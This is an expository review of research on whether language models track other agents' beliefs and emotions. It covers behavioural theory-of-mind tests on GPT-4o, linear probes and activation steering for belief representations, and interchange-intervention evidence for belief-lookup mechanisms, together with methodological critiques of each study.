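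Pan and Bergen tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 20 claims like the one about Julian, using 20 different verbs. Each claim had one fact that made it more likely and one that made it less likely. The models rated from 0 to 1 how certain the speaker was. The comparison with the explicit model used only "know" and "think", the two verbs it covers. Pan and Bergen measured how well each model predicted earlier human ratings with the Akaike information criterion, for which lower is better. The explicit model scored 221.6, GPT-4 309.3, GPT-4o 342.0 and GPT-3.5-turbo 380.4. Adding the explicit model's predictions to any language model's significantly improved the fit to the human ratings, but adding a language model's predictions to the explicit model's did not.

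Pan and Bergen conclude that human-like inferences of this kind might require explicit representations of belief. But the comparison gives the explicit model an advantage, because its three free parameters were fitted to human ratings from closely related experiments, while the language models were not adjusted in this way. The explicit model also wasn't closer to people's ratings in every respect. For "know", GPT-4's ratings did not differ significantly from people's, whereas the explicit model's were 0.14 too high. For "think", GPT-4's were 0.25 too low and the explicit model's 0.22 too high, although the explicit model better captured how the ratings rose with the prior. When the researchers asked what the speaker *believed* instead of what he was *certain* of, GPT-4's ratings varied with the prior more like people's did, but they no longer reflected the differences between verbs.

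*Understanding Epistemic Language* (2024) found a similar advantage for an explicit model on a different task. People watched an agent search a maze for keys hidden in boxes, then rated sentences about what the agent believed. A Bayesian model captured their graded ratings, but GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did not. The Bayesian model used a language model only to translate the sentences into a formal language. Both studies measure how well a model matches people, and a system could match them poorly and still reason about minds coherently in its own way.

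### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, therefore compared GPT-4o mainly with itself. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They expect such a model to be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it works equally well in different settings) and consistent (the actions it predicts fit the mental states it infers from actions).

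In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He has a belief about what is in each container, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. They took its predictions from the probabilities it gave to the words "box" and "basket", not from written answers.

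GPT-4o agreed best with a model of rational choice that used beliefs, desires and costs, and less well with versions that left out some of these. This is encouraging, but the test is easy. Crossing the room to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks that the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. That is true in only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a system that always answers "box" would agree with the full model 85% of the time.

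To test whether GPT-4o was using an abstract theory, Muchovej and colleagues translated every combination into a story about a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The full model again matched GPT-4o best, but less closely than before, and the second-best match was now a version that ignored beliefs. If GPT-4o's theory were abstract, the correlation between its answers in the two settings should be close to 1. For predicted actions, it was 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 for both together.

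Part of this gap may come from the wording. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) print their prompts in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, a shorter early version of the study. They ask which container John *would* take fruit from, but which film screening Alex *should* go to. The prompts also state what the films really are. Someone told this might well say that Alex should go to the film he would enjoy, whatever he believes about it. If the 2026 study kept that wording, the wording could explain why a version without beliefs did so well. Waiting 85 minutes longer may also be a bigger sacrifice than walking fifty steps, in which case even a perfectly coherent observer would give different probabilities in the two settings.

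### Do the predictions fit the explanations?

The test of consistency uses the link between prediction and explanation from Anna's case. Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's own action predictions as the likelihood in Bayes' rule to calculate which beliefs and desires it should infer from each action. They then compared these with the ones it did infer. In the 2026 study, the two did not match in either setting. For the films, the early version reports correlations of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

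These correlations depend on the priors. The formulas in the early version effectively treat all beliefs and desires as equally likely. GPT-4o may have a reasonable prior that people usually have true beliefs, and the prompt states which beliefs are true. Its inferences about beliefs would then differ from the calculated ones even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly, just as our conclusion about Anna changed when the prior went from 50% to 90%. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask GPT-4o for its priors and use them in the calculation.

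A more lenient test, which needs no priors, feeds the inferred mental state back to GPT-4o and checks whether the model predicts the action that the state was supposed to explain. In the early version, GPT-4o predicted the action for films in 83.5% of cases from desires, 81.1% from beliefs and 88.9% from both. In the 2026 study, it again fell short of full agreement in both settings, and Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated.

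That conclusion seems too strong. An observer that ignored the action would infer the same mental state whichever option the character chose. That state leads to only one of the two options, so the observer would score 50%. Full agreement may also be impossible, because some of the actions make no sense. If Alex likes both genres and still waits 90 minutes, no belief about the films explains the wait under the researchers' own model of rational choice. Such cases make up one in six of the belief questions, so an observer who followed that model perfectly could reach only 83%. GPT-4o's limit may differ because its predictions do not always follow the model, but 81.1% is clearly higher than we would expect if its predictions and inferences were unrelated.

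The case against GPT-4o is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests, but some of it remains. The correlation of 0.18 for desires across settings is very low, and the wording of the question about actions can't explain it, since GPT-4o answered a separate question about desires. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided using human answers as the standard, but without them we don't know how closely people's answers about fruit would agree with their answers about films.

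### No theory of mind, or skill without a theory

If better tests confirm the incoherence, GPT-4o has no theory of mind on Muchovej and colleagues' definition, because it lacks a single causal model that it uses in every setting, both to predict behaviour and to infer mental states from it. But if theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states and predict behaviour from them, GPT-4o could have much of that ability without such a model. It might have one skill for predicting where people look for things, another for predicting which films they choose, and others for explaining what they did. Each skill could respond to what people believe, even if the results were sometimes inconsistent. Muchovej and colleagues consider a version of this possibility, in which a language model has many narrow theories instead of one.

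One could separate these possibilities by giving GPT-4o a new fact and checking which of its answers change. Suppose the prompt adds that Jason hates any kind of effort or delay. If GPT-4o has a general theory, this should change its predictions about fruit, its explanations of Jason's fruit choices, and its answers about which film he will see. If the predictions and explanations about fruit change but the answers about the film don't, it has a theory limited to that setting. If only the predictions change, it has a skill at predicting that it doesn't use to explain. One should then repeat the test, varying what Jason believes. If the predictions don't respond to his beliefs even within one setting, GPT-4o has no skill at predicting from beliefs that needs explaining.

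Muchovej and colleagues tested only a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the results don't establish whether current models would also fail. They expect other language models to fail, because such models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns, but they accept that later ones might succeed. Repeating the test isn't always possible because it requires the probabilities of individual words, which some companies don't release.

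*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models make decisions coherently enough that one hidden state can reconstruct their behaviour across 16 prompts, with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. This is indirect evidence because it concerns the beliefs that explain a model's own decisions, and a system can act coherently without having a coherent understanding of other agents.

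*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) did test what models attribute to others, by asking them to list what each character in a story believes. The best score was 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. When models were given the beliefs and only had to classify them, for instance as true or false and as private or shared, the best score was 86%. They had particular trouble working out which character had access to which information. Models may have left out some beliefs as too minor to list, and the reference lists came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had checked against human annotations of 21 stories. Even so, newer models evidently don't always give a complete and accurate account of who believes what when asked.

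## Reading mental states from activations

Models often left out some of the characters' beliefs in Bawatneh and colleagues' test. When this happens, we can't tell from a model's answer whether the network never worked out those beliefs or did but failed to use them. Researchers can use a probe to look for the missing information in the activations, then change the activations to see whether the answers change too.

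### How to build a probe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with stories from a dataset called BigToM. In one of them, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. After the story comes a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four versions:

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True from Noor's point of view | True in fact |
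|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

The network reads many labelled texts like these. For each one, the researchers record a vector of activations *x* at the last token, where attention may have brought together information from the whole story. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a number *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

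$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the statement is true from Noor's point of view. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the network, so that the probabilities fit the labels *y* (1 for true, 0 for false) of the *N* texts as well as possible. It does this by minimising the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{y}_i) \,\big]$$

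The weights also define a direction. If the activations move along *w*, the probe's answer shifts towards "true".

The probe then has to classify stories outside its training set, ideally including new kinds of story. If Noor misses the swap in every training story because she is busy, the probe may learn to detect busyness. A story in which she is busy but sees the swap in a mirror would expose this.

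The labels must also keep Noor's belief separate from the facts. A probe that reads only what is in the pitcher will always be right about the facts, but right about Noor's point of view only half the time. The four versions also help test whether the network combines the facts with what Noor saw. Suppose the activations contained one number for whether the statement is true in fact and another for whether Noor saw the swap, but nothing that combined the two. Together, the two numbers determine what is true from Noor's point of view, because she agrees with the facts exactly when she saw the swap. But no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four versions, so a linear probe would get at most three right, or 75%. If a linear probe reliably does better on new stories, the network has already combined the two pieces of information.

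### What the probes found in Mistral

Zhu and colleagues mainly studied Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe on each head, which is one of a layer's parallel attention operations. In many heads, the probe accurately predicted whether the statement was actually true. In most heads, the probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the statement was true from the character's point of view, but in a group of heads in the middle layers, it was right more than 80% of the time.

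That is only a little above the 75% limit, and the best of many heads will look slightly better than it is because some heads score well by luck. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish all four versions at once. This worked for some heads in the middle layers, so a single head can carry information about both the character's belief and the facts.

### Pushing along the direction

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers changed the activations as the model answered questions about the stories. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to the output of each:

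$$x' = x + \alpha\, s\, \theta$$

The vector $\theta$ is the direction, *s* is how much the activations normally vary along it (their standard deviation), and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. This is called steering. They tried the direction in which the statement becomes true for the character, the direction in which it becomes false in fact, and a joint direction from the four-way probe for statements that are true for the character but false in fact. Random directions served as a control. These are the scores on questions about what the character believes, in per cent:

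| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, true for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, false in fact | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, joint | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, true for the character | 73 | 50 | 42 |
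| DeepSeek, false in fact | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, joint | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Pushing along the joint direction nearly doubled the share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly, while pushing along random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that something along the joint direction affects Mistral's answers, but it may be less specific than the character's belief. The joint direction is the one for characters who are mistaken, so pushing along it could act as a hint that the story involves a false belief. The drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% on true beliefs fits that reading, although Zhu and colleagues attribute part of it to answers in an invalid format.

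In DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised the false-belief score by 27 points but left the joint score at 38%, below the 40% produced by pushes in random directions. The share of stories for which the model answered exactly one version correctly rose from 46% to 61%. The model answered more often as if the character had missed the change, but it was hardly any better at distinguishing the versions in which the character had missed it.

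In Mistral, a probe could read the character's belief using the direction for that belief alone, but pushing the activations along this direction had no useful effect on the model's answers about it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the facts may have overpowered the signal for the belief.

They also applied the joint direction from the belief questions to two other tasks, predicting what the character will do and inferring what she believes from her action. Mistral's joint score rose from 26% to 33% on the first task and from 16% to 22% on the second, but its true-belief score on the second fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek's joint score rose from 31% to 37% on the first task but did not improve on the second. The direction therefore has some influence beyond the task that produced it, but the effects are small. The researchers also traced which words of the story most affected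 the activations along such directions. These were mainly the words a reader would need, those for what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether she noticed it.

### Larger models and altered prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models from two families, Llama-2 and Pythia, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the whole vector that each layer passes to the next, not on separate heads. Probes could read the facts with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, often from the earliest layers. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, and accuracy varied by model. The best probe reached about 80% in Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters and about 60% in a Pythia model of similar size, which was trained on far less text.

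Further training to follow instructions helped smaller models most. It raised the accuracy of reading the character's belief from activations by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 26 points in a Pythia model, but made little difference to the largest Llama-2. In behavioural tests, by contrast, Trott and colleagues found that such training had no significant effect on the false-belief task once they took model size into account. Both results can be right, because training may make information easier to read from the activations without the model making better use of it.

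Bortoletto and colleagues then altered the prompts. Putting ten random tokens before the statement made the character's belief harder to read, as did adding a statement from an unrelated story. Specifying that the statement was about the end of the story also lowered accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to help. Only stating the character's initial belief helped. The facts remained readable throughout, with about 95% accuracy even after the unrelated statement. The representation of the character's belief is evidently more fragile than that of the facts. A reader who understood that Noor missed the swap would still know it after seeing ten meaningless tokens.

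For steering, they used a method that needs no probe. For each story *p* they took a right continuation $c^{+}$ and a wrong one $c^{-}$, and averaged the difference between the activations *a* that the two produced in a given layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c^{+},\,c^{-}) \in D} \big[\, a(p, c^{+}) - a(p, c^{-}) \,\big]$$

They added a multiple of *v* at every position after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, this raised the share of stories the model got right in both versions from 47% to 91% on beliefs, from 38% to 54% on actions, and from 31% to 87% on inferring beliefs from actions. Zhu and colleagues' probe-based method reached 59%, 47% and 48% on the same three tasks. The smallest chat model gained only two percentage points on beliefs.

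A joint score of 91% can't come from favouring one answer, but it isn't clear what the vector represents. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret it as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. Since it comes from comparing right continuations with wrong ones, it could instead strengthen whatever makes a model choose the right answer. In a control where the event in the story was irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink, steering also improved every model's results. The researchers take this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere, but it also suggests that the effect is not specific to differing points of view.

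### Video and negotiation

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the probe-based method to two models that take video as well as text. The videos show two agents in a small three-room grid, where an agent can't see past a closed door. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes could read the character's point of view from many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last. However, some of the probe's negative training examples showed the scene from the wrong perspective, so the probe may have partly learned to detect a mismatch between the video and the text.

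Steering raised this model's joint score from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each question. Steering seems mainly to have stopped the model from giving the same answer to both versions. The reported figures for the other model, Qwen2-VL, are inconsistent. If it answered 60.4% of true-belief questions and 97.4% of false-belief questions correctly after steering, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of the pairs, but the reported joint score is 31.2%.

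*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) used a second copy of the model instead of a probe. The first copy processed a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers then inserted its activations from one layer into the second copy and asked that copy what each negotiator wanted, believed or intended. With Llama-3, the second copy identified one negotiator's wants correctly in 40.8% of cases when the activations came from layer 2, and in 2.4% when they came from layer 24. The paper concludes that a model encodes mental states mainly in its early layers, although the linear probes found characters' beliefs in the middle layers.

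The method may explain the disagreement. A linear probe can compute very little, but the second copy is a complete language model, so it can infer the mental states itself if the activations it receives still closely resemble the words of the dialogue. Even layer 0, at the start of the stack, gave 37.4%. Early layers may therefore hold only the dialogue, in a form that the second copy can process.

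*CoSToM* also used a different kind of steering, training small additional sets of parameters in the early layers until the second copy answered correctly, instead of pushing activations along a fixed direction. This raised accuracy from layer 24 from 2.4% to 51.5%. Human judges also rated how well the model's replies in negotiations reflected the other side's mental states, and the score rose from 0.165 to 0.485 out of 1. Because the training used 1,335 labelled dialogues, these gains show that a model can learn to make such information available and that this helps it negotiate, but not that the original model already had the information.

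### Users, characters and the assistant

Noor is only a character in a text, but the user of a chat assistant is a real person whose beliefs the model may need to take into account. Researchers could probe for a model's representation of its user in the same way, using conversations instead of stories. For example, they could write messages from users who do or don't think their flight has been cancelled, and train a probe to distinguish them. Whether the flight has been cancelled would have to vary independently of what the user thinks, or the probe might detect the cancellation instead of the user's belief. A probe for the user's age or profession would be easier to build, but it would show only that the model has registered something about the user, not that it represents what the user thinks.

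The closest evidence concerns emotions and comes from Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character experiencing that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions to get one direction per emotion. They also removed components that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

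These directions came from story characters, but they were also active in conversations. When users mentioned a dog's death or a break-in without naming a feeling, the directions for "sad" and "afraid" were active. In eight conversations where the user's feelings differed from those one would expect in the reply, the researchers compared the directions' activity at the end of the user's message with their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11), but activity at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply well (correlation 0.87). The same direction for "afraid" can thus be active for a character, a user or the assistant.

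An emotion direction can be active during a user's message even when the user doesn't feel that emotion, so reading the user's feelings from activations can give the wrong answer. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The direction for "terrified" was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, even during the user's own message. The user wasn't terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation as the model's assessment of the situation.

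A system can use one direction for everyone's fear and still represent others as others, just as people use the same concept of fear for themselves and for their friends. But it must also link the emotion to the right person. If Anna is calm and Carl is afraid, activity along the calm and fear directions does not indicate which of them is afraid, just as a sum of vectors does not indicate who thinks the key is in the drawer.

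The study found signs that the model links emotions to particular people. In 16 short texts, two people had different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the model's later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The study also used dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, and found distinct representations for the present speaker and the other speaker. The model may therefore use attention to retrieve the right person's emotion when needed, without keeping a permanent record of how each person feels. The emotion directions alone don't show how the model makes the link.

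Pushing activations along these directions also changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities, applying the "blissful" direction to an activity made it more attractive, and applying "hostile" made it less so. This shows that the directions influence what the assistant prefers, but not that the model uses them to predict what someone else will do.

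### When a probe learns the task itself

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a permanent record of each speaker's emotion. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues from the same collection, it picked the right one of 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large set of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They suspected that it had learned peculiarities of their dialogues instead of a representation the model uses generally. Its accuracy on the new dialogues could not rule this out, because those dialogues shared the same peculiarities.

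A probe with many adjustable weights may also learn the task by itself, and Bortoletto and colleagues' largest probes had 16,385. The usual remedy is to train the probe on a control task with meaningless labels. Suppose our stories use 40 names, each appearing in both the training and the test stories. We toss a coin to give each name a label, so every story about Anna might be labelled 1 and every story about Carl 0. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to compute these labels, so a probe can predict them only by learning which name goes with which label.

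Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the control labels:

$$S = A_{\text{belief}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

Here is how two probes might do on 200 test stories:

| Probe | Accuracy on beliefs | Accuracy on coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 55% | 29 points |
| Larger, nonlinear | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but it learns the coin tosses almost as well as the beliefs, so its 92% accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has computed. Its selectivity is 4 points, with a standard error of about 3 if we treat the two accuracies as independent, so the difference could easily be chance. The linear probe's selectivity of 29 points, with a standard error of about 4, is much better evidence. The network may still contain the information when selectivity is low, but this probe is too powerful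 to establish that it does.

Bortoletto and colleagues used a related control from work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They shuffled the belief labels among the stories, and probes trained on the shuffled labels performed at chance. For Llama-2, the probes with real labels did clearly better. Pythia's scores were too low for a meaningful comparison. But shuffling is a weak control if the test stories are new, because nothing then connects a story to its label. Even a probe that had memorised every training story would score about 50%. Names that recur in the test stories avoid this problem, since what the probe has memorised can then raise its score.

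In their other, more informative check, they reduced the activations to the few directions of greatest variation and trained much smaller probes on these. The smaller probes kept most of the accuracy, so the result does not depend on having thousands of weights. However, neither check rules out that a probe is detecting a clue that accompanies the belief rather than the belief itself. If busy characters always miss the swap, for example, a probe that detects whether a character is busy will be small and highly selective. Ruling this out requires stories in which the clue and the belief do not always occur together.

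### Information the network doesn't use

A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the model's output. Li, Shi and Deng give the example of a model that can report that its negotiating partner wants firewood but then offers water. A probe might well detect the partner's preference in the activations as the model makes that offer, even though the preference did not affect the offer.

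Steering is meant to test whether the model uses a direction, but a strong push can move activations into a range that ordinary text never produces. A change in the answer then shows that the direction can affect the model, not that it normally does. Steering with random directions at the same strength helps rule out general disruption, and the joint score shows whether the model has merely switched to the other answer. Replacing activations with those from a closely matched story is a more natural change, because the network itself produced them.

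Even a selective probe on a state that the network uses cannot distinguish intuition from explicit inference. A network that recognises the plot of Anna's story and one that infers her belief step by step may both have a state for "drawer" at the last token. A probe could detect that state in both networks, and pushing the state towards "box" could change both answers. The computer program that keeps a row for each character would pass the same tests if we probed its memory.

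The layer where a belief becomes readable also doesn't show whether the network derived the belief from the facts or recognised it directly. In Bortoletto and colleagues' models, the facts were readable early and the character's belief later. A network could produce this order by first representing where things are and then correcting for what the character had missed, or by recognising both directly but needing more layers for the more complicated pattern. The later state depends on the earlier one only in the first case, and a probe that reads each state separately can't reveal that dependence.

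## Finding out whether the network infers step by step inside

A network works out Anna's belief in steps if its later states depend on its earlier ones as some procedure requires. To test this, researchers write down the procedure and interfere with the network at one step at a time. If the procedure links roles to values and looks them up, and the network follows it, the prediction is symbolic, even if the network answers immediately.

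The main method is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the network were following the hypothesized steps.

### Copying activations between two stories

The key story ends with "Anna will look for the key in the", and the network answers "drawer". In a second story, Carl puts a coin in a jar and watches Dora move it to a hat. This text ends with "Carl will look for the coin in the", and the network answers "hat". Suppose we copy the vector at the final "the" in one layer from Carl's story into Anna's. The new answer depends on what that vector contained:

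| What the copied vector contains | Answer in Anna's story |
|---|---|
| the word for the place | hat |
| a pointer to the second place mentioned | box |
| nothing that affects the answer | drawer |

"Box" would be the most interesting result, because the network doesn't give that answer to either story on its own. It would suggest that at this layer the network had determined which place to name but had not yet retrieved the word for it.

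The vector might instead record only that the character saw the move, which would also lead to "box". A third story can distinguish the explanations. In it, Carl is out of the room, and the text mentions the coin's new place first: "Into a hat Dora puts the coin that Carl left in a jar." Carl will look in the jar, which is the second place mentioned. A pointer to the second place would still change Anna's answer to "box", but a record that the character missed the move would leave it at "drawer".

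Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of texts and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network and the procedure agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \text{network}(o_i;\, h \leftarrow h(c_i)) = \text{procedure}(o_i;\, V \leftarrow V(c_i)) \,\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is the original text, $c_i$ is the text that supplies the activations *h*, and *V* is the variable in the procedure that *h* is supposed to carry, such as "which place". The bracket counts as 1 if the network and the procedure give the same answer and 0 otherwise. If the network switches to the other place in 72 of 80 pairs like Anna's and Carl's, the pointer hypothesis scores 90% at that layer, and the hypothesis that the vector already contains the word can score at most 10%. If nothing were copied and the network answered the original stories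 correctly, both hypotheses would score zero.

Researchers often copy only part of a vector, choosing that part by searching for the directions that best produce the predicted answers. A flexible enough search may find directions that can change the answer even though the network doesn't normally use them. Researchers can avoid this problem by copying whole vectors, or by removing the directions from an ordinary run and checking whether the network still gets the answer right.

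### How Llama fetches what Bob believes

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. In one of them, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say immediately what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no belief about it. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe.

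The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. All three answered between 88% and 97% of the questions correctly. Many smaller models did much worse. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72%, and only 31% when the stories specified who could see whom. Each interchange experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

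In the procedure that Prakash and colleagues propose, the network tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance as it reads, so Bob is the first character and Carla the second. At the word "beer", it gathers copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle and stores them next to the tag for "first drink", which binds the three together.

When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network carries their tags to the last position of the prompt. These tags match the copies stored at "beer", and attention brings back the tag for "first drink". That tag matches its own copy at "beer", so a second round of attention brings back the word itself.

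Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The network puts two copies of a tag in different places, one beside information that may be needed later and one where that information would be used. In the attention formula, the later copy shapes the query, the earlier copy shapes the key, and the information beside the earlier copy is carried forward as the value. They suggest that training favours this arrangement because a story doesn't determine which question will follow, so it helps to label information for later use.

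To test the procedure, they asked what Carla believes the cup contains, to which the right answer is "coffee", and copied vectors from other stories:

| Copied vectors | New answer | Layers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| last position, from a story with new drinks and the characters in reverse order | tea | from 56 |
| the same | beer | 34–52 |
| the two drinks, from the same story with its sentences reversed | beer | 33–38 |
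| characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
| characters and containers, with nothing held fixed | coffee | no change |

In the story that supplied the vectors for the first two rows, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. From layer 56 on, copying the vector at the last position changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector contained the word by then. In layers 34 to 52, the same copying consistently led to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story, but the model wouldn't give that answer to either story on its own. These layers therefore contain something like "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

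The third row is evidence for the binding. Both stories contain the word "beer", but in the reversed one Bob and his bottle come second. Copying the vectors at the drinks therefore changes the tags on those words but not the words themselves. To answer the question about Carla, the network looks for the tags of the second character and the second container, which are now at "beer".

In the last two rows, Carla's name and her cup carry the tags for "first". If the tags stored at the drinks stay the same, the question leads to the first drink. If those tags can change too, both copies change in the same way and still match, so the answer remains "coffee". The procedure predicts both results, which makes a lucky fit less likely.

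### When one character can see another

Another version of the story adds, "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now believes the cup contains coffee. Without the first added sentence, the right answer about his belief would be "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character could not see the other and copied in vectors from stories in which he could. In layers 10 to 23, copying the vectors for the sentences about who sees whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the vectors for the question and answer did this only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but copying both together worked throughout.

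They explain the gap by another lookback. The network creates a tag for the relation between the two characters and places one copy at the sentence that describes the relation and another at the question. If an intervention changes only one copy, the two no longer match and the network retrieves nothing. A single direct transfer from the sentence to the question would leave no gap, because the information would always be in one place or the other, but a transfer spread over several layers might leave one, because each intervention would then affect only part of the information.

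It is less certain what this lookback retrieves. When the researchers blocked attention from the sentence about seeing to earlier parts of the story, the intervention worked less well, which suggests that the sentence collects the tag of the person seen. With only two characters in the story, they could not rule out other explanations.

In stories like Bob and Carla's, nobody has a *false* belief, because each container gets one drink and a character either knows what it is or has no belief about it. In the story about the key, if Anna watches Ben move it, she is linked to both the drawer and the box, so the network also has to select the later location. CausalToM doesn't test whether it can do this.

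Prakash and colleagues therefore ran some of the experiments on BigToM, which includes the story about Noor, the barista. In one version, the right answer was "almond milk", the second of the two milks mentioned. They replaced the vector at the last position with one from an unrelated story, whose answer was its first option, "thrilling plot". In layers 33 to 51, this changed the model's answer to "oat milk", so the copied vector acted as an instruction to take the first option. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM doesn't allow all the changes their other experiments need.

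### Belief and reality as a matter of routing

Prakash and colleagues varied who believes something, whereas Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, varied whether the question is about a belief or the facts. One of their texts is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues studied versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

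First, Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that control the colour in the model's answer. If these directions marked a colour as believed, the ones found with questions about Anna's belief should have little effect on questions about reality. But they also controlled the answers about reality, 87% to 95% as strongly as the directions found for each kind of question. Steele and colleagues conclude that the network has a shared "value slot", which holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

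The activations did contain the mark. In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished a believed colour from a real one. But the directions that control the answer don't carry this distinction, so a researcher who relied on the probe would have looked in the wrong place for what controls the answer.

They found the distinction at the end of the question instead. The models usually complete the neutral question "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers copied a few directions into this question from the last position of another text about a belief, such as one asserting that Carl believes the door is green. The models then always answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. If the directions carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". Directions from texts about reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief. Steele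 and colleagues call these directions routers because they select which colour the network reads out.

The router for belief and the router for reality are largely separate, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. The models also rely on these routers in ordinary runs. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo 2, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The removal result is better evidence than the copying alone, because it rules out directions that work only when someone interferes with them.

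In other stories, the model has to derive the belief from who saw what. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers swapped whom Carol saw, the models changed their answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what hardly ever changed the answer. Yet in the models without instruction training, directions found with either kind of belief also controlled the other, at 74% to 97% of full strength. So stated and derived beliefs seem to be stored in the same place.

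In both accounts, the network stores labelled material and reads it out when a question requires it, rather than keeping a finished answer to every possible question about a belief. Steele and colleagues also adopt the visibility lookback as the way a derived belief reaches the slot, but they tested this only by changing the text and did not locate the lookback inside their models.

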